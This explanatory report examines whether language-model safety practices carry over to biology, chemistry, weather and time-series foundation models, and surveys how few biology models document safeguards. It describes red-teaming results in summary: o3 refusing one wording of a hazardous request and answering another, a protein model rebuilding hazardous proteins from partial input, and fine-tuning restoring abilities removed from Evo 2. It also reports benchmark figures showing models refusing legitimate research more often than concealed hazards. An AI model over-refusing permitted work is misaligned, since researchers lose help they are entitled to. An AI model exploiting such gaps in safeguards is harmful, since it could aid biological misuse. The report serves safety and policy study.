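# Whether language-model safety practices spread to biology, chemistry, weather and time-series foundation models

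## What did the new models inherit from language models, and which safety practices could have come too?

A foundation model is a machine-learning model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks in its field. The best known are large language models, which learn from text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers have since built foundation models for other kinds of data. Biology models train on DNA and protein sequences, chemistry models on the positions of atoms, and weather models on the state of the atmosphere. Time-series models train on numbers ordered in time, such as hourly electricity demand or a shop's weekly sales.

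The builders of these newer models reuse much of the training infrastructure developed for language models: architectures (the mathematical layout of a network), code libraries, methods for spreading a training run over many processors, and the websites where developers post finished models. Over the same years, language-model developers also adopted a set of safety practices: they publish short documents on each model's uses and limits, test whether it could help someone do serious harm, widen access in steps, and get people to try to break it. A biologist who installs a language-model training library does not get these practices with it. Whether developers in other fields adopted them has to be checked, and the answer may differ from field to field.

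How much each field took from language models matters because a team that copies a language model almost whole has seen up close how language-model developers work, while a team that borrows a few engineering tricks may never have looked at their work.

### Four models and what they borrowed

Chronos, a time-series model from Amazon, inherited the most from language models. In *Chronos*, Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024) asked what separates a model that predicts the next word from one that predicts the next value. They kept T5, a language model from Google, almost unchanged and converted numbers into a form it could read. A language model picks its next token (a word or a piece of one) from a fixed vocabulary, whereas a time series can take any value. Chronos therefore divides each value by the average absolute value of the series so far, which puts sales from a corner shop and a supermarket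 chain on the same scale. It then assigns the result to one of 4,094 equal bins between −15 and +15, each of which is a token. Two special tokens, for padding and for the end of a sequence, bring the vocabulary to 4,096. Resizing the vocabulary was the only change the architecture needed.

Chronos also kept the standard training objective for language models, cross-entropy. This loss depends only on the probability the model gives the correct token, so a near miss counts the same as a distant one, even though bin 200 is closer to bin 201 than to bin 900. The team kept the end-of-sequence token, which a forecast does not strictly need, because it made language-modelling libraries convenient to use. They left most other settings at the defaults of *transformers*, a library from Hugging Face, which runs the main public repository for downloadable models.

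Chronos inherited T5's design and tools, however, without benefiting from what T5 had learned from text. When Ansari and colleagues started some models from T5's trained weights and others from random numbers, the randomly started models reached a lower training loss, and their forecasts were as good or slightly better. A later version, Chronos-Bolt, reads values in blocks and outputs quantiles of the forecast directly, but *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) still describes its backbone as the standard T5 stack.

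The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, developed the DNA model Evo 2 with the chip maker NVIDIA and several universities. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, trained it on 9.3 trillion DNA letters by next-token prediction, in which the model predicts the letter that follows a given stretch of genome. They call it a language model. Its architecture, StripedHyena 2, differs from the Transformer design behind most language models because it combines attention, the Transformer's central operation, with three kinds of convolution. At a context of one million letters, it runs about three times as fast as an optimised Transformer.

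Apart from that architecture, almost everything about the model is familiar from language models. The team assembled its training code from DeepSpeed, GPT-NeoX and Transformer Engine, which are widely used to train large language models. They trained on short stretches first and long ones later, which they describe as best practice for natural-language models, and they tested the model's memory with a "needle in a haystack" test, hiding 100 letters in up to a million random ones. NVIDIA's *Understanding the Language of Life's Biomolecules Across Evolution at a New Scale* reports that the largest version was trained on 2,048 of the company's H100 processors. Brixi and colleagues estimate that the run took about 2.25 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a sixteenth of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 language model and about five times the figure for OLMo 2, a fully open one. NVIDIA's acknowledgements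 also list Greg Brockman, co-founder and president of the language-model company OpenAI, among the contributors.

Aurora, Microsoft's weather model, descends from language models indirectly, through computer vision. In *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024) treat each weather variable as an image of the globe and cut it into patches. An encoder based on the Perceiver, a general-purpose attention design, compresses the patches, and a 3D Swin Transformer moves the compressed state forward in time. The Swin Transformer was developed for images and applies attention within local windows, but it is a variant of the Transformer, which began in machine translation.

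Aurora's training method came more directly from language models. The team pretrained one model on more than a million hours of Earth-system data to predict conditions six hours ahead, then fine-tuned it separately for air pollution, ocean waves, cyclone tracks and high-resolution weather. For longer forecasts, the model takes its own output as its next input, much as a chatbot extends a sentence. Bodnar and colleagues say they were inspired by foundation models in other fields, and cite OpenAI's GPT-4 and the molecular-structure model AlphaFold 3. They also measured the effect of model size, a practice that language-model research made common, and found that validation performance improved by roughly 6 per cent for every tenfold increase in size.

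UMA, from Meta's research laboratory, has the least in common with language models. Chemists use it as a fast substitute for density functional theory, a computationally intensive method of calculating the energy of a set of atoms from quantum mechanics. UMA is a graph network and does not use sequences of tokens. Each atom is a node that exchanges numerical messages with neighbours less than 6 ångströms away, and the mathematics guarantees that when the molecule is rotated, the predicted forces rotate with it. Given this design, one would expect UMA to have inherited only general software and the use of Hugging Face, where Meta posts the weights.

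It goes somewhat further. Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (2025), in *UMA*, adapted the "mixture of experts", a device they credit with making language models more efficient. Such a model holds many sets of weights and draws on only some of them for each input, so that it can grow without every calculation growing too. The usual version would not do for chemistry, because switching abruptly between experts could put jumps in an energy surface that has to be smooth. So the team blended linear experts:

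$$y=\sum_k \alpha_k (W_k x) = W^* x, \qquad W^*=\sum_k \alpha_k W_k$$

Here $x$ is the input to a layer, $W_k$ are the weights of expert $k$, and $\alpha_k$ is its share in the blend. The shares depend only on properties that stay fixed during a simulation, such as the elements present and the total charge. The program can therefore compute $W^*$ once, before the simulation starts, and every later step takes about as much computation as in an ordinary network. UMA's medium version has 1.4 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million for any one structure.

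Wood and colleagues knew language-model engineering well and kept the parts that worked for chemistry. They fitted scaling laws, split the model across processors as developers of large language models do, and trained in BF16, a low-precision number format. BF16 alone worsened accuracy by as much as 20 to 50 per cent on some tasks, so the team had to finish training at higher precision.

If safety practices spread with technical similarity to language models, Chronos should have the most and UMA the fewest, with Evo 2 and Aurora in between.

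### Four practices and where they came from

The model card, the oldest of the four practices, did not begin with generative language models. It is a short document, published with a model, that states the model's intended use, training data, test results and limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, presented at a conference in 2019, and wrote sample cards for a program that detects smiles in photographs and one that flags toxic comments. They worried mainly that a single accuracy figure can hide poor results for some groups, so they asked for results by age, sex and skin type. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) counts nine sections in their proposal, which cover the model and its intended use, the training and test data, how results were measured and broken down, ethics, and caveats, with no section specifically about deliberate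 misuse.

Model cards spread because Hugging Face adopted them. Members of the original team moved there from Google, and the site then built in the card as a text file with a block of machine-readable labels at the top. Anyone who uploads a model there gets the same blank file, whether it is a language model or a weather model. Because the card is practically one of the platform's tools, it is the most likely of the four practices to spread with them.

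Staged release means giving access in steps, from few users to many or from a hosted service to downloadable weights, as the risks become clearer. OpenAI set the pattern in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. It withheld all but the smallest version because it feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, and later the 774-million and 1.5-billion versions. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI said it went ahead partly because there had been minimal evidence of misuse. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) counts four sizes over nine months and says the gaps were meant to leave time to watch for malicious users and study possible harms.

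The same work records how staged release can fail. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later. This matters for scientific models because most end up as open weights (parameters that anyone may download, run and modify), which developers can no longer withhold. A gated download page, which makes users identify themselves and accept terms first, is a weaker measure than staging because it records who took the model but does not slow the release.

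In red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail or cause harm so that its developers can fix the faults. Soldiers and computer-security firms did this long before AI developers. It became a research subject for language models in 2022, when DeepMind had one model write questions meant to draw offensive replies from another, and Anthropic paid crowd workers to attack its models in conversation.

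Misuse evaluations, which test before release whether a model can help someone do serious deliberate harm, came last. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 made such tests company policy, included help towards biological weapons among the dangers to check, and tied precautions to the results. In an evaluation, testers answer a fixed question and get a result that the developer can compare with a threshold, while red-teamers search more openly, without knowing in advance what they will find. In practice, a single exercise can count as both.

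### How firmly the practices hold among language models

All four practices are now routine at the leading language-model companies. In April 2026 Anthropic cited a leap in Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability and gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could use it to secure their software. Anthropic decided who got the model based on a judgement about misuse, which is how these practices should work together.

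Few models have a company like that behind them, and safety documentation on Hugging Face is less consistent. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the site's 500 most-downloaded open-weight foundation models as of 11 January 2026. The developers they discuss are mostly makers of language models, such as Meta, Google, Alibaba's Qwen team, DeepSeek and Mistral. Of the 500 models, 498 had a model card. Safety-specific fields appeared in 75.2 per cent of cases, but only 21.2 per cent came with an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses that the user accepts as part of a licence or terms of service.

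The figure of 75.2 per cent makes the field look more careful about safety than it is. Chae and colleagues searched the cards for keywords from a US government risk framework, which shows only that a card mentions a term. They found terms from the category covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers in the cards of 256 models, but this doesn't show that half of the most popular open models have been tested for these dangers. The team's own reading of the cards suggests otherwise, since safety sections often rely on general disclaimers that the model might produce harmful content and omit how anyone tested it, what failed, and under what kind of attack.

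Downloads explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how much governance language a model card contained. The developer's identity explained a good deal, with safety terms common in Meta's and Google's cards and sparse in Qwen's. An earlier analysis of about 32,000 cards, *What's documented in AI?* (2024), found that model cards had a moderate effect on downloads. The two results are compatible because a developer who wants users has a reason to write a card, but apparently much less reason to fill in the part about risk.

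Besides reporting their survey, Chae and colleagues call for a standard safety card, a standard use policy, and licences rewritten to include a use policy. They concede that developers who report on themselves will be tempted to leave things out. Their counts don't depend on these proposals and matter for any comparison with biology or weather. Almost any scientific model will look neglected if the standard is Anthropic's handling of Mythos. A scientific model posted on Hugging Face is more fairly compared with the typical language model there, which has a card that probably mentions safety but often reports no safety test.

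### Form and substance

A safety practice can therefore exist as a document or procedure even though nobody has tested a risk and reported the result, as the example models show.

The Aurora card on Hugging Face follows the model-card format but contains only a licence, a few subject labels, one sentence on the contents, links to the code and the paper, and a citation. One label gives the model's language as English, a field left over from the template, since a weather model has no language. Microsoft documents Aurora more fully in its own model catalogue, where a longer page includes responsible-AI documentation and a section on limitations.

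Before downloading UMA's weights, a user must give a full legal name, date of birth and organisation and accept Meta's *FAIR Chemistry License v1* (2025), which forbids, among many other things, work on weapons and illegal drugs. Meta does not offer the model in China, Russia or Belarus. The policy also forbids spam, fake reviews and passing off the model's output as human-made. These rules seem to have been written with text generators in mind, since UMA computes the energies of atoms. The model card reports no test of whether UMA would help anyone make a weapon or a drug. UMA borrows the least from language models technically but has the most visible piece of language-model paperwork, which is some evidence against the expectation that practices follow architecture.

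Among the four, Evo 2 is the clearest example of substantive safety work. Brixi and colleagues excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and other complex organisms from the training data. They then measured how poorly the model handled such viruses and red-teamed it by trying to make it generate proteins from human pathogens, with results they call effectively random. They published these findings with the model. Citing a commitment to open science, they released the weights, code and data under an open-source licence, without staging the release or restricting access.

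### The checklist

For each named model in the four fields, the same four questions apply, and each has a weak answer and a strong one.

| Practice | Question | Form | Substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Is there a card? | A page exists under the model's name | It reports limits or risks and how someone tested them |
| Misuse evaluation | Did the developer test, before release, whether the model helps with serious deliberate harm? | A statement that the developer considered misuse | A described test with a result |
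| Staged or gated release | Did access widen in steps, or must users identify themselves? | A sign-up form, or a hosted version that came first | Someone reviews applicants, or findings at one step can hold up the next |
| Red-teaming | Did testers try to make the model fail or cause harm? | A mention that it took place | An account of what they tried and what came out |

A "no" in this table means that no public document shows the practice. The developer may still have followed it, since companies run tests that they never publish, and documents turn up in unexpected places, as Aurora's did. The language-model figures can also miss practices that exist. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but the models' cards and licences don't mention it, so Chae and colleagues left it out of their count. That is reasonable, because users can hardly follow a policy they never see, but Qwen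 accounts for 19.2 per cent of the 500 models, and counting its policy would have raised the share with a use policy from 21.2 to about 40 per cent.

A "yes" also needs some care, since nearly all of the evidence comes from the developers. Outsiders can repeat and dispute a result if the developer describes the method, but not if the developer only offers a sentence of reassurance. Some blanks may be harmless. It is clear what a misuse evaluation should look for in a model that writes DNA, but less clear for a sales forecaster.

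## Which language-model safeguards can work on a model that does not use language?

Several well-known safeguards for language models depend on requests and answers being in words. Someone who wants help with a crime usually has to describe it, and a person or another program can read and judge the answer. Models for biology, chemistry, weather and time series take and produce strings of letters or arrays of numbers. Some safeguards still work on these models, some need rebuilding, and some cannot be applied.

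### What goes in and what comes out

A language model takes in words and returns words, though recent ones can also read attached files.

Evo 2 takes in a stretch of DNA and can return new DNA that continues it, or a likelihood, a number for how plausible the stretch is given the genomes in the model's training data. Biologists use the likelihood to study mutations by changing a letter of the DNA, running the model again and seeing how much the likelihood changes. Brixi and colleagues found that it changed much more for mutations that alter a protein than for those that do not. Protein models do similar work on strings of amino acids, and some also accept or produce three-dimensional structures.

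UMA takes in the element and position of every atom, and optionally the total charge and spin. The user also chooses which of five training datasets' calculation settings the model should imitate. It returns the energy $E$ of the structure, and the force on atom $i$ follows from how the energy changes as that atom's position $r_i$ changes:

$$F_i=-\frac{\partial E}{\partial r_i}$$

A simulation program uses these forces to move the atoms slightly, then runs UMA on the new positions. Wood and colleagues note that one simulation can repeat this thousands or millions of times.

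Aurora's input is the atmosphere itself, as a grid of numbers. Bodnar and colleagues write the state at time $t$ as an array $X^t$, with one value for each weather variable at each latitude and longitude. The model $\Phi$ takes two successive states and predicts the next one:

$$\hat X^{t+1}=\Phi(X^{t-1},X^t)$$

A ten-day forecast takes 40 six-hour steps. Weather centres supply the starting states, using existing systems that combine observations into a picture of the whole atmosphere.

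Chronos-2, the successor to Chronos, forecasts a time series from its past values. It can take in up to 8,192 past time steps and predict up to 1,024 future steps at once (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026, *Chronos-2*). Users can add related series, such as planned promotions or a weather forecast. For each future step, the model returns 21 quantiles, which *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (2026) lists as running from 0.01 to 0.99. The outcome should stay below the 0.9 quantile, for example, nine times in ten. Like its predecessor, the model rescales every series first, so the same network can forecast epidemics, economic indicators and river flow.

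### Refusal training needs a visible purpose

In refusal training, developers give a language model examples of requests it should decline and reward it for declining them. This works only if a request gives some indication of what the user wants to do and the model can output a refusal.

Suppose someone who wants to hurt people tries all five kinds of model, each time with an input that many honest users also submit.

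A language model can look for clues to why someone is asking how to produce a certain protein, even though any biology student might ask the same thing. The wording of the request, an explanation in an earlier message, or a poor answer to a follow-up question may reveal the person's purpose, though the model can miss all of these clues.

The user of a DNA model submits a sequence. A vaccine researcher and someone planning harm would submit the same sequence if they worked on the same organism. Software might recognise that the sequence comes from a pathogen, but that would not show what the user intends to do with it.

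With UMA, the person submits the atoms of a toxic molecule. A chemist designing a detector for that molecule would submit the same atoms and get back the same energy. Here too, software could recognise the molecule.

Aurora's input does not reveal even the subject of the person's request. The state of the atmosphere at noon today is the same for everybody, so the person submits the same grid as a shipping company or a farmer and receives the same forecast. The data doesn't show how they plan to use tomorrow's wind. The same is true if they give Chronos-2 a city's hourly electricity demand, which the grid operator also forecasts every day. Once the model has rescaled the numbers, nothing in them indicates that they measure electricity.

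Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) argue in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that refusal training requires a model that represents intent and can decline a request, and that models of DNA and protein mostly do neither. Evo 2 writes in the four letters of DNA, so it cannot write a refusal. Its developers could train it to return nonsense for certain inputs, but that would be closer to removing an ability than to refusing a request. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists this family of safeguards as common for language models and only theorised for biological tools.

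Language-model training methods can also work on models that do not use language. Chan and colleagues describe ProteinDPO, which applies preference training, a standard way of shaping chatbots' behaviour, to a protein model. Laboratory measurements of stability replace human preferences, and the model learns to propose more stable proteins. Developers can therefore steer a protein model towards a property they can measure, but they cannot teach it to tell a well-meant request from a malicious one when the two are identical.

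Language models also refuse dangerous requests inconsistently. *BioTIER* (2026) put dangerous biological questions to 52 leading models and found that their compliance rates differed by more than 90 percentage points. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model two differently worded requests for the same hazardous information. The model refused one because its wording sounded malicious and answered the other in full.

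Language models do particularly badly when the danger is in data attached to a request. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 fictional tasks whose wording looks harmless and whose hazard emerges only from analysing a file, along with 61 legitimate tasks adapted from published research. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 1 to 62 per cent on the concealed hazards and from 7 to 74 per cent on the legitimate work. Nearly every combination refused the legitimate tasks more often. The two rates had a correlation of 0.91, which the team attributes to the surface wording of the requests. A language model given a sequence without revealing text therefore loses much of its advantage over a model that does not use language.

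OpenAI's answer to the wording problem was to judge the output instead of the user's apparent intent. During training, Yuan and colleagues score each response for helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$, both between 0 and 1, and reward the product:

$$r=h\cdot s$$

A clearly unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. This looks like a better starting point for models without language because it depends less on how the user phrases things. But the safety score comes from a grader that checks the answer against a written policy. Applying this to DNA or energies requires another way to tell harmful outputs from harmless ones, and finding one is also the main difficulty with output filters.

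### Output filtering needs a host and a definition of harm

An output filter checks what a model has produced before the user receives it. The developer or a third party has to host the model, because a user who downloads the weights can leave the filter out. A main argument for hosted access in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is that the developer can monitor how people use the model and keep its safeguards in place. Evo 2, UMA, Aurora and Chronos-2 can all be downloaded, so a filter could cover only the people who chose a hosted version.

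The filter also needs a definition of harmful output. For text, developers can write a definition and train a classifier to apply it. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) argues that judging a generated protein sequence requires structure predictors and toxicity classifiers, which existing safety tests for language models lack. Comparing the sequence with a list of known hazards is simpler but misses some cases. Chan and colleagues report that DNA suppliers' screening did not reliably catch altered versions of hazardous proteins produced by protein-design software, although revised screening did much better. They want filters to consider a sequence's function as well as its similarity to known hazards.

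Using a language model as the filter does not solve the problem. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested five models as judges of raw sequences and found none reliable. Its alternative is an output filter adapted for biology, which removes any prose accompanying a proposed genetic design, so that persuasive wording cannot change the verdict, and then applies fixed rules to the design. This suggests that the Forum's description "only theorised" is already becoming outdated for this kind of safeguard.

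Filtering UMA's outputs would be pointless, because an energy is a harmless number whatever the molecule. A host could instead check the submitted atoms, for example against a list of controlled chemicals. Meta could add such a check to its online demonstration of UMA, where visitors can try prepared examples but need approved access to submit their own structures. Chemistry models that propose new molecules are closer to Evo 2, since a filter could recognise their outputs.

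A filter that blocks dangerous content would not work on weather forecasts, because people need to be warned of violent storms. Software can flag impossible temperatures or negative sales, but these quality checks do not address misuse.

### Red-teaming and evaluation without a conversation

Testers usually red-team a chatbot by talking to it. They rephrase a request, invent a backstory or approach the forbidden subject over several turns. They can't do this with a model that doesn't hold conversations, but they can still search for inputs that produce bad results.

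Red-teaming has already found weaknesses in biology. EvolutionaryScale removed hazardous sequences from the training data of its protein model, ESM3. Chan and colleagues cite a red-teaming study in which testers gave the model partial information about known hazardous proteins, and it reconstructed them in a large share of attempts. The testers didn't need to converse with the model, but they needed a reference set of hazardous proteins to compare the results with.

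For UMA, Aurora and Chronos-2, the same kind of search would mostly find mistakes, such as a molecule whose energy is badly wrong, a storm the forecast misses, or a small change in past sales that throws off the prediction. These mistakes can hurt people who rely on the models. But searching for them tests reliability, and would provide little evidence about whether somebody could use an accurate model to do harm.

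Misuse evaluations require a harmful ability that testers can name and score. For biological models, Chan and colleagues suggest testing whether a model can generate hazardous sequences or predict virulence, among other abilities. They also warn that a model can pass some sequence tests by using simple statistics, such as sequence length or the mix of letters. A high score would then be weak evidence of biological skill.

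Testers evaluating UMA would have to ask what it adds to the software chemists already have. UMA approximates density functional theory, which anyone with enough computing power can run, and according to Wood and colleagues, models of this kind cut a calculation from hours to less than a second. Testers could measure whether that speed matters for a harmful project. It is hard to see what they would measure in Aurora or Chronos-2, because neither has a harmful skill separate from forecasting well.

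### Data exclusion needs a hazard that sits in known data

Leaving hazardous material out of the training data works if the dangerous ability depends on that material and developers can find it. Genomes of viruses that infect people meet these conditions fairly well, because public databases label genomes by organism.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) bases a system of data controls on the idea that leaving data out of training can limit a model's abilities. It sorts biological data into five levels and leaves the lowest, which holds the vast majority of the data, unrestricted. Its main evidence is that ESM3 and Evo 2 both did worse on viruses after their developers left viral data out. For Evo 2, Brixi and colleagues found no correlation between the model's likelihoods and how well proteins from human viruses function.

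Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge their assumption that a model's abilities stay close to the information in its data. The levels would need revising if models could work out what a virus does from large amounts of ordinary sequence data, and the team notes that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. Someone who has the weights can also train the model further on the excluded data, and Chan and colleagues describe a study that partly restored Evo 2's abilities this way. Excluding data therefore works best when the data are hard to get or the developer keeps the weights.

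Dangerous knowledge is harder to isolate in language models because it is spread across many documents that also contain useful science. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a model may infer hazardous facts from harmless ones.

Leaving known poisons out of UMA's training data would probably make little difference, because the model could still apply what it had learned from similar molecules. It was trained on about half a billion structures covering nearly every pairing of non-radioactive elements, and the forces between atoms follow the same physics in a poison as in a medicine.

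Removing storms from a weather model's training data would make it worse at the forecasts people need most. One version of the time-series model Chronos-2 was trained only on synthetic data, so there were no records of real events to remove.

### Gated access needs a host, and a model card needs an author

An access gate checks the user, not the model's input, so it works the same way for every kind of model. Meta can ask for a legal name before letting anyone download UMA, even though UMA doesn't take text as input. A gate does need a host that controls the files and a way to verify users.

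Carter and Butchello divide biological tools into four risk levels and would release only the lowest level fully and openly. Users of the other tools would have to pass some test of legitimacy, which could be less strict for a hosted version than for downloaded weights. They also point out that a developer can publish the code and training data but keep the weights, which still limits access if few people can afford to train the model themselves.

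Developers can also use staged release with any model, but its purpose is to let them learn from each stage before moving to the next. A chatbot's host can check its logs for signs of misuse, whereas the logs of a weather model such as Aurora would contain thousands of copies of the same atmospheric data and reveal little about misuse.

Model cards have the fewest requirements of these safeguards. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that their framework "can be used to document any trained machine learning model", and said developers could tailor its sections. They asked for results by instrument and environment as well as by group of people, and the first two suit scientific models. A weather card, for example, could give errors by region and season. Wood and colleagues already report UMA's errors separately for materials, catalysts, molecules and crystals, so they have done most of the work for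 a UMA card.

### How well each safeguard fits

The table covers only technical fit. A developer may have other reasons to use or skip a safeguard. A safeguard that works directly can still be weak. The chemistry column refers to models like UMA that calculate energies.

| Safeguard | Language | Biology | Chemistry | Weather | Time series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Works directly: purpose can show in the wording | No equivalent: a sequence does not show its purpose | No equivalent: atoms do not show their purpose | No equivalent: everyone submits the same atmosphere | No equivalent: past values do not show their purpose |
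| Conversational red-teaming | Works directly: testers talk to the model | Works if adapted: testers search with sequences | Works if adapted: finds errors more than misuse | Works if adapted: finds missed or false forecasts | Works if adapted: finds unstable forecasts |
| Misuse evaluation | Works directly: testers can score answers | Works if adapted: needs biological scoring | Works if adapted: must measure gain over existing software | No equivalent: no separate harmful skill | No equivalent: no separate harmful skill |
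| Output filtering | Works directly if hosted: classifiers read text | Works if adapted and hosted: must predict what a sequence does | Works if adapted and hosted: must check the atoms going in | No equivalent: dangerous weather is what users need to know about | No equivalent: no value is harmful in itself |
| Data exclusion | Works directly, but hazardous knowledge is scattered | Works directly: pathogen data are labelled | No equivalent: poisons and medicines share the same physics | No equivalent: the model needs storms to learn from | No equivalent: no hazardous records to remove |
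| Gated or staged access | Works directly: the host checks the user | Works directly: same reason | Works directly: same reason | Works directly, but logs reveal little between stages | Works directly, but logs reveal little between stages |
| Model card | Works directly: needs only an author | Works directly: can report excluded organisms | Works directly: can report errors by type of material | Works directly: can report errors by region and season | Works directly: can report errors by type of series |

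## How common are safety practices among biology models?

Several safeguards would work on biology models, but few developers report using any. In *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found documented safeguards for only 3.2 per cent of 1,196 models. The 1,196 include frontier language models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which Epoch counted where they were relevant to biological research. Without them, the share was 1.4 per cent.

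### How Epoch counted

Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, commissioned the survey. Epoch searched two academic databases and a chemistry preprint server for papers introducing models released since about September 2024. The searches returned roughly 34,000 results. GPT-5-mini, a small language model, classified each result as a yes, no or maybe for relevance, based on its title and abstract. Epoch kept the maybes, because missing a relevant paper would be worse than checking an irrelevant one, and then filtered again using the full text. Staff manually downloaded 478 papers that their program could not fetch, and left out about 165 more that they would have had to buy individually.

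Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash then extracted each model's name, size, training data, availability and safeguards, with word-for-word quotations as evidence. Epoch's staff reviewed 72 "notable" models by hand. A model could qualify as notable through its makers' reputation, a paper in *Nature* or *Science*, more than 100 citations, or more than 1,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Among the remaining 1,124 models, staff checked only the entries with a reported safeguard. This catches safeguards that Gemini wrongly reported but not those it omitted, so 3.2 per cent is closer to a minimum than a best estimate.

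Epoch also instructed Gemini to count only concrete actions as safeguards, such as removing dangerous pathogens from the training data. If a paper acknowledged that people could misuse the model but argued that open release would do more good than harm, Gemini was to record no safeguard.

Epoch also tracked risk assessments and risk-related evaluations. A risk assessment is a formal process before the decision to release a model, such as threat modelling or a consultation with biosecurity experts. Risk-related evaluations, which include misuse evaluations and red-teaming, test whether the model can do something dangerous. Epoch did not measure how many models had model cards or staged releases.

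### From percentages to models

Epoch found a documented risk assessment for 2.5 per cent of the models and a risk-related evaluation for 2.3 per cent. About 3 per cent had at least one of the two. Frontier language models made up 60 per cent of the models with an assessment and 68 per cent of those with an evaluation.

Epoch withholds the safeguard records of individual models, but its percentages allow approximate counts. It reports that 3.2 per cent of 1,196 models have safeguards, and only 38 models would round to that figure. The 95 per cent it reports for frontier language models would fit 21 of 22. That would leave 17 of the other 1,174 models with safeguards, which matches the reported 1.4 per cent.

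| Practice | All 1,196 models | Frontier language models (about 22) | Other models (about 1,174) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any safeguard | 38 (3.2%) | 21 (95%) | 17 (1.4%) |
| Risk assessment before release | 30 (2.5%) | 18 (82%) | 12 (1.0%) |
| Risk-related evaluation before release | 28 (2.3%) | 19 (86%) | 9 (0.8%) |

All the counts in the table, apart from the total of 1,196, are a reconstruction from rounded percentages. Epoch did not publish them.

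The types of safeguard are consistent with the same reconstruction. Among the 17 models outside the frontier group, about 11 use what Epoch calls post-training safety techniques, six exclude hazardous training data, and one filters inputs or outputs during use. These counts add up to 18, so at least one model has two kinds of safeguard. Of the 21 frontier language models with safeguards, about 20 filter inputs or outputs during use and 13 restrict access.

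It is surprising that 11 models use post-training techniques, because a model that takes only DNA or protein sequences as input cannot distinguish an honest request from a malicious one. Epoch's survey also includes research agents, in which a language model plans biological work and operates specialised tools, and these may account for some of the 11. An agent takes requests in words and can refuse them. Epoch names two systems outside the frontier group that have adopted pre-release checks, and one of them, Google's AI Co-Scientist, is such an agent. The number of safeguarded models that work without language may therefore be well below 17, although Epoch sometimes calls the whole group "non-LLM".

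The gap between 95 and 1.4 per cent also exaggerates the difference between language and biology models, because the 22 frontier models come from a few large companies, while universities produced the vast majority of the biology models. Most language models are not frontier models, and safety sections often relied on general disclaimers in the sample of popular open-weight models that Chae and colleagues studied.

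It is fairer to compare only prominent models. Epoch reports safeguards for 35 per cent of its notable models, or 25 of 72. Those 72 probably include all the frontier language models, in which case about four of the other 50 have a safeguard. That is 8 per cent, compared with roughly 1.2 per cent of the 1,124 less prominent models. Four is a small number to draw conclusions from, but prominence alone does not explain the gap between the frontier language models and the others.

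### What the survey could have missed

Gemini read papers, so a developer who describes a safeguard only on a download page, in a model card or in terms of service would appear to have none. Access restrictions are particularly easy to miss because Epoch counts them as safeguards but didn't include them in the list of safeguard types it gave Gemini. A biology model behind a sign-up form could therefore have been labeled "none described".

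Epoch also says it has limited insight into models that drug and biotechnology companies build for their own use. Many of these never leave the company, which strongly restricts access, although the companies probably do this more to protect trade secrets than for biosecurity.

Gemini also listed different sizes of the same model as separate entries, so one team's decision could add several models to the group with safeguards or the group without them. The 17 safeguarded models may therefore come from fewer than 17 teams.

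These problems would have to be very large to change the overall result. If Epoch had missed two of every three safeguarded models outside the frontier group, the true number would be 51, or 4.3 per cent.

*Announcing our expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025), an earlier Epoch count, found safeguards for fewer than 3 per cent of just over 360 biology models, or 11 models at most. The most capable models, such as ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, tended to have more safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the figure as 3 per cent of 375 models, but it cites Epoch's announcement and so does not independently confirm the finding.

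The two surveys cannot show whether safeguards became more or less common. Villalobos and Atanasov prioritised recent models at the frontier of capability, scale or scientific impact, while the 2026 survey covered much more of the obscure literature. Villalobos and Atanasov also counted risk evaluations as safeguards, whereas the 2026 survey reports them separately. Both surveys found low rates of safeguards despite choosing models differently, but the same organisation conducted both with money from the same funder.

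### How many of the models are dangerous?

Many biology models pose little hazard, so a low rate is not in itself a failure. A program that predicts whether the gut will absorb a drug candidate, for example, hardly needs a biosecurity review. Chan and colleagues argue that evaluators should focus on abilities linked to large-scale harm rather than treat all of a biological model's outputs as equally worrying. Epoch sorted the models by purpose but did not rate how dangerous they are.

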